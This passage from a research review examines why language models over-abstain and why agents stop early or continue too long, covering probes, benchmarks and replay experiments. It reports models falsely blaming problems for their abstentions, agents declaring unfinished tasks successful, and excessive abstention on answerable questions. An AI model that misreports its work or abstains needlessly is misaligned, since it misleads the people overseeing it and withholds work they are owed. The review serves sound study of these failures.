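Results also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4 percent of the problems in one set, the highest rate in the study, and got 52.5 percent of those right on a second attempt, no better than chance. Most of those abstentions therefore look justified. In other cases, accuracy on the second attempt was as high as 83.4 percent. All three models also chose "Unknown" far more often, 85.1 percent of the time, when the conclusion was undetermined. The option therefore seems to have made the models abstain too readily without destroying their ability to tell determined from undetermined problems. According to a note in the paper, a partner company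 hosted the models, and they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not apply to the public versions.

Ling and colleagues also argue that late layers override a correct answer. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the score for "Unknown" rose sharply in the last 8 of 33 layers when the prompt offered it as an answer. But they compared this with a prompt that never mentioned the word, and naming a possible answer would normally raise its score. They also used a classifier to read the conclusion of each written line of reasoning that had ended in "Unknown". It classified 40.6 percent of the conclusions as the right answer and 37.4 percent as the opposite answer, a difference small enough to be chance. There is therefore little direct evidence that the late layers had a correct answer to override.

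### Models' own explanations of why they abstained

The same study asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult and they had given up, or because the information was insufficient for any correct answer. Depending on the model and the set of problems, they chose the second explanation between 94.6 and 100 percent of the time, which was false because every problem had an answer.

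The design encouraged that reply. A model had only two reasons to choose from, and neither mentioned the extra option or a mistake in its reasoning. The conversation also contained the model's earlier reasoning, so it could explain its choice by repeating what it had already written. In one published example, that reasoning ends by stating that the facts neither support nor contradict the conclusion.

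Even with a better questionnaire, a model's explanation of its abstention would be weak evidence of the cause. The model produces the explanation afterwards, in new computation that may not have access to whatever raised the score of "Unknown". It could be giving an explanation that any reader of the conversation could give, which researchers could test by asking a second model to explain the abstention from the same conversation. If the second model's explanations were right just as often, the first model's would add no evidence about its own workings.

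These reports also attributed the fault to the problem nearly every time in every set, even though the models could apparently solve many of the problems in some sets and almost none in others. Accuracy on the second attempt ranged from chance to 83.4 percent. The reports therefore can't be used to tell whether a model could have answered.

A stronger test would start with an abstention whose cause researchers already know, such as one they produced by steering. If the model's explanation then cites a problem with the question, that explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. Such explanations can still suggest hypotheses, for example that the model abstained because a particular fact seemed to be missing. Researchers could test that hypothesis by supplying the fact and repeating the question.

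### The scale of the problem

The broadest measurements come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that lack an answer, rest on false assumptions, omit necessary details or otherwise do not allow a definite answer. The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Rates of correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

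Training for reasoning made abstention worse in two models, which correctly abstained 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Giving one of them more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. However, one had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so doubt in its reasoning is a poor sign that a question is unanswerable.

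Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of a sample. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which include the label for whether abstaining would be correct. This could bias borderline verdicts towards the label.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across six model families, including newer ones such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning models again did worse at abstaining, and wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have abstained.

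### Reasoning models that neither answer nor abstain

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how reasoning models respond to mathematics problems that lack necessary information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, and limited them to 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
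|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Every model failed more often by reasoning until it reached the limit than by inventing an answer. When a model reached the limit, the first thing to explain is why it never produced the end-of-thinking token, not why it preferred an answer to an abstention.

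Liu and colleagues argue that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, the models could say "I don't know" in more than half of the cases that had reached no conclusion. The models could also often explain the flaw, but the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable. By the end of the reasoning, linear probes on the activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80 percent accuracy in most models. By then a model may have written that a value is missing, so the probe could be detecting the effect of that statement. The interruptions provide the best evidence of the three, because they show that the model could abstain when made to reply at that point.

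The researchers used the probe to choose when to intervene, then either stopped the reasoning there or stopped it and inserted a warning that information might be missing. In Qwen3-8B, stopping alone raised abstentions from 47.2 to 59.2 percent, but it also raised invented answers from 16.6 to 30.3 percent. With the warning added, abstentions reached 75.3 percent and invented answers fell to 12.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on answerable problems. The warning without the forced stop raised abstentions almost as much, to 73.6 percent.

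The warning stated that there were signs of missing information and included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model's reasoning depended on that information. Because this gave the model the probe's conclusion in words, the warning's success does not show that the model had already reached that conclusion. Inserting the same warning at random points in both answerable and unanswerable problems would show how much of the improvement comes from the signal in the activations and how much from the instruction.

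## Observations of agents that stop too early or too late

When an agent leaves a task half done, its last message often looks like any other finished reply. The run ended there partly because of the program that runs the agent.

### How an agent's run ends

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined what ends a run in 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software packages that run an agent's loop of tool calls. The toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic end the run when the model responds with text and no tool call. Others, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, give the model a "finish" tool, and a few end the run when the model's text contains an agreed phrase. Several also limit the number of steps, so that a run ends even if the model never stops.

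In 13 of the 17 frameworks, a run's normal ending depends on the model's output. In three, it depends on the program's own code, and the documentation for the remaining one doesn't make clear which rule applies. The researchers picked the frameworks for their prominence, so these counts don't show how common each rule is among agents in general.

Under the first rule, the program ends the run when the model's message contains no tool call. Suppose a coding agent writes "The bug is in the date parser, so I will fix that next" and ends its turn without calling a tool. The program then ends the run with the bug still there. Nothing in the message indicates that the model decided to quit. The stop token doesn't indicate this either, because the model also ends its turn after requesting a tool.

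A stop is easier to study when the model calls a finish tool than when the run reaches its limit. To call the tool, the model has to write its name, so a researcher can ask what raised that name's score above the other tools' scores. When a run reaches its limit, the model made no decision to stop, so the researcher has to ask why it had not finished by then.

These differences don't always show up in logs. OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, marks any run "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call, even though it has a separate status for stuck runs. Wang and colleagues also ran eight models on 12 scripted tasks under the no-tool-call rule. In 45.5 percent of the runs, the agent stalled because the model wrote text when it should have acted.

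### Premature termination

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the task is complete. It defines a termination miss, or failure to terminate, as continuing after the task is complete. Applying either definition requires checking from outside the agent whether the task is complete, for example with hidden tests. A run that reaches its limit with the task unfinished fits neither definition.

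*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents 104 tasks that each required writing a whole software repository, and counted a run as an early stop if the agent called the finish tool within 100 turns. Qwen3 in thinking mode stopped early on 49.0 percent of tasks and never called the tool on 46.2 percent. The corresponding figures were 13.4 and 84.5 percent for GPT-5, and 0 and 1.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Both measures are rough, because a quick success would count as an early stop, and a run without a finish call could have ended with a plain message or at a limit.

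Newer models stop early too. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get the software behind research papers running. The agents themselves ended 102 of the 181 failed runs by five models, and reported success in 60 of those. The share ranged from 42 of 47 failures for GPT-5.4-Mini to 5 of 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini-3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 32 failed runs themselves. They ran a meaningful check before stopping in every one, but they tested the wrong target or tested less than the benchmark required. Stopping after a successful check is reasonable, so the mistake to explain in those runs is the earlier choice of check.

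Agents can also stop early because they don't know how to continue. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acted as advocates for patients, with up to 150 actions per case. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped before the limit in all 87 cases it left incomplete, while Muse Spark 1.2 used all 150 actions in 33 percent of its runs. When the researchers supplied a verified route to the solution, Gemini's success rate rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent and Muse Spark's from 44.0 to 97.2 percent. This suggests that Gemini stops early when it cannot find a route, whereas Muse Spark often continues to the limit.

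### Failure to terminate

To find out when a coding agent could have stopped, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved its changes to the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If a run has $S$ steps and the code first passes at step $F$, the share of the run that comes after the solution is

$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

If a run first passes at step 30 and ends at step 48, 37.5 percent of its steps come after the first pass. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The "Verified" set uses Python, and the "Multilingual" set covers nine languages.

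| Model and task set | Median share of steps after the first correct version | First edit already correct | Correct version broken and never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 36% | 80% | 4% |

The first column covers only successful runs, and the other two cover all runs that reached a correct version at some point. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median share of 54 percent on Verified. In the settings the researchers broke down by activity, agents spent 48 to 63 percent of the later steps on verification, such as running tests.

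As with surplus reasoning, these figures rely on hindsight, because the agents could not see the hidden tests and so could not know that their first correct version was correct. Laguna solved 48 percent of the Multilingual tasks. Of its runs that reached a correct version, 8 percent ended without one, so about 52 percent of all its runs must have reached one. Stopping each run at its first correct version would therefore have added about four percentage points, while always submitting the first edit would have solved only about 25 percent of the tasks.

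A model can finish a task without reporting that it has, or report finishing a task that it hasn't. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed 20 models in simulated homes. The models saw only camera images, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report. InternVL3.5-38B and Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the required state in about 40 percent of 1,000 episodes, but Doubao reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of all episodes, and InternVL in only 17.4 percent. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often filed false reports.

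Chen and colleagues then gave the agents feedback on their actions. The models completed more tasks, but some still failed to report correctly, so trouble carrying out actions can't fully explain those failures.

### How well agents judge their own progress

Wang and colleagues compared agents' progress reports with the facts. They had models handle simulated customers' telephone and internet problems and end each message with one of four tags, which meant that the model still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

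| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped its tags in a format that the original scoring rejected. The scores in the table disregard this wrapper. "Before acting" counts either of the first two tags.

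Among the models that scored lowest mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong but properly formatted tags named a stage that the task had already passed. Only 10 to 18 percent marked the task complete, which is the error that could end a run early, so the low scores don't mean that these models were about to stop. The wrong tags that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra gave after completion also named earlier stages, so a program that relied on them would continue too long.

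In a separate set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool that the model still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. Some of the rise may come from how models interpret the task, since a model could reasonably treat its own part as complete once another system is responsible for the rest.

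### What probes have found inside agents

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested whether a model's activations early in a run can be used to predict that the run will fail. They collected 800 runs from each of three models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in each of two environments: TextCraft, where an agent crafts items from recipes, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. After each of the first six rounds, they applied a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the agent's action. They kept all runs of the same task on one side of each data split, so the probe was never tested on a task from its training data.

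For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe ranked a failing run above a successful one 86 percent of the time after the first round (an AUC of 0.86). For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the AUC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. A comparison model that used only visible signs, such as token probabilities, text length and error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round.

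Using such a monitor to stop runs early saved up to 60.2 percent of generated tokens when the target was to let 90 percent of eventually successful runs continue.

The early signal may largely reflect task difficulty. After one round, an agent has had little opportunity to make a mistake, but its activations already contain information about the task. Splitting by task prevents the probe from memorising particular tasks, but the probe can still learn that long recipes often fail. The comparison model had no access to the task's content, so its poor first-round result doesn't rule out this explanation.

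*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses within-task AUROC, a better measure for this purpose because it holds task difficulty constant. It measures how well a probe can tell failed from successful runs of the same task. The study applies it to linear probes after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, with random noise and shuffled labels as negative controls.

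#### Step-by-step success

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, probed for success at each step. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. They scored each step by continuing the run from that point several times and averaging the final rewards. They labelled a step as successful or failing only if its score clearly fitted one of those two groups.

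In ALFWorld, probes at four layers were 60 to 95 percent accurate between steps 2 and 10. In ScienceWorld, they were 83 to 100 percent accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50 to 100 percent on new kinds. Leaving out ambiguous steps makes the problem easier. The test sets also seem to have been small, because every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5 percent, as it would be with 20 examples per step. Steering the ScienceWorld agent towards "success" at step 3 raised its accuracy by only 1.1 percent, which is little evidence that the direction controls the agent's behaviour.

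#### Agents that settle early

An agent might also settle on one reading of a question long before it finishes. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B as it searched for evidence to answer 100 HotpotQA questions. They ran the model ten times on each question and measured how similar its activations were across runs at step 4. When the activations were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was also negative in two other models and on a second set of questions.

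Much of this is because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar activations and similar lengths. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variability better than activation similarity did, with a correlation of −0.63, and controlling for it removed the association between activations and variability. The association was also absent on hard questions. Activation similarity did not distinguish questions the model usually answered correctly from those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

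In a controlled test, the researchers kept the first steps of each run fixed and then told the model to commit to a strategy. Run lengths varied 28 percent less than after a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy did not improve. They varied 15 percent less than with no added instruction, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The neutral instruction made the activations more similar without making run lengths less variable, so similarity alone is a poor sign of commitment. Because the study compares separate runs, it can't show when any single run settled on a strategy.

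#### From predicting failure to explaining a stop

A probe that predicts failure does not explain why an agent stops. A WebShop agent can fail by buying the wrong item, by searching until it reaches the limit or by leaving early, and a high failure score could mean any of the three. A probe for stopping would have to be trained to predict whether the model is about to end the run. Researchers would have to test it separately on finished and unfinished tasks and, as with any probe, follow up with an intervention.

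### What training on when to stop changes

Models can learn to stop for the wrong reason. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions for a separate model to make the diagnosis. With ordinary fine-tuning on sampled conversations, the Qwen model became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

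*CaRT* instead trains models on matched pairs of conversations. In one, the last question and answer raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percent, and the correct decision is to stop. In the other, a different last question and answer leave that chance below 30 percent, and the correct decision is to continue. Both have the same number of questions, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. The training examples also include a written reason for each decision.

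In three example conversations, a model trained on the pairs became much more likely to stop just when the decisive answer appeared. The full method led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning did worse there than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

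The written reasons had mixed effects. On 102 matched conversations, the model trained without them made the right decision 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for the full method and 56.7 percent for the original model. A new classifier on the full method's activations reached 77.4 percent, compared with 64.5 percent on those of the model trained without the reasons. However, the classifier's test set had only about 30 conversations, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

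These results show that training can change what an agent's decision to stop depends on. They don't explain why an untrained agent stops, but the matched pairs would be a good way to test that. If the agent still stops when the decisive answer is replaced with an uninformative one, then having enough information isn't the reason it stops.

### Tracing one early stop

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run that would be worth analysing more closely, in which qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project but stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code. In its last message, which began with "Stopping", the model reported that it had completed "Stage A (Ideation)" and ended with "Ready for your next instruction."

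The first step is to separate the program's rule from the model's output. The recorded stop reason was the end of the model's turn, so no limit had cut the run off. The model wrote a message without a tool call, and the program treated that as the end of the run. If the program had replied "The task is not yet complete", the model might have written the experiment code on the next turn. Wang and colleagues tested a program of this kind on their scripted tasks.

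A researcher can restore the conversation and files to their state before the agent's last message, then regenerate that message many times. If 95 of 100 replays end without a tool call, something in the saved state explains the stop. If only 5 do, chance in sampling explains much of it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) also started agents from saved states, at points where the work was incomplete. Under an ordinary controller, the agents stopped without sufficient support in 40 of 66 runs. With a rule that required evidence before stopping, they did so in none of 66.

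The third step is to compare the final message with the tool call it replaced, such as one that creates the experiment file. Replaying from several points within the message works better than replaying from its end, because almost any model would end its turn after "Ready for your next instruction". If 40 percent of replays started just before the word "Stopping" end without a tool call, and 99 percent of those started just after it do, the researcher needs to explain why the model chose that word. The researcher could then copy activations from a replay that called the tool into one that was about to write "Stopping", and see whether the model calls the tool.

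*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports the closest experiment. It used pairs of requests, one with a verb that called for analysis and the other with a verb that called for action. Copying the layer 24 activation at the last prompt position from the action request into the analysis request made a tool call the most likely start of the reply for every held-out pair. However, the experiment tested replies to single requests, not decisions to abandon a long task.

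Such a patch might also only raise the score of the token that opens a tool call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models choose between tools, controls for this by removing the part of its steering direction that directly favours the tool's name. The remaining direction still affected the choice in earlier layers. The same control would work for an early stop.

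Finally, the researcher would vary the context. The model may have stopped because its instructions divided the project into stages, or because it expected a user to reply. The researcher could remove the stage labels in one set of replays and state that no user will reply in another, leaving the rest of the history unchanged. Unrelated edits of similar length would serve as a control. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used a similar method to study agents that repeat finished steps. A Qwen agent repeated a booking in 36 percent of replies when its own record of the booking was rewritten as ordinary prose, and in 79 percent when the record was erased.

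Researchers have replayed agents from saved states, varied the context of a single turn, and patched the choice between text and a tool call, but they did so in separate studies and mostly to answer other questions. None of the studies described here applied all the steps to one early stop, and patching a run that an agent was about to abandon has only been proposed. If a model is available only through an outside service, researchers could replay the run and vary its context but not examine the model's activations.
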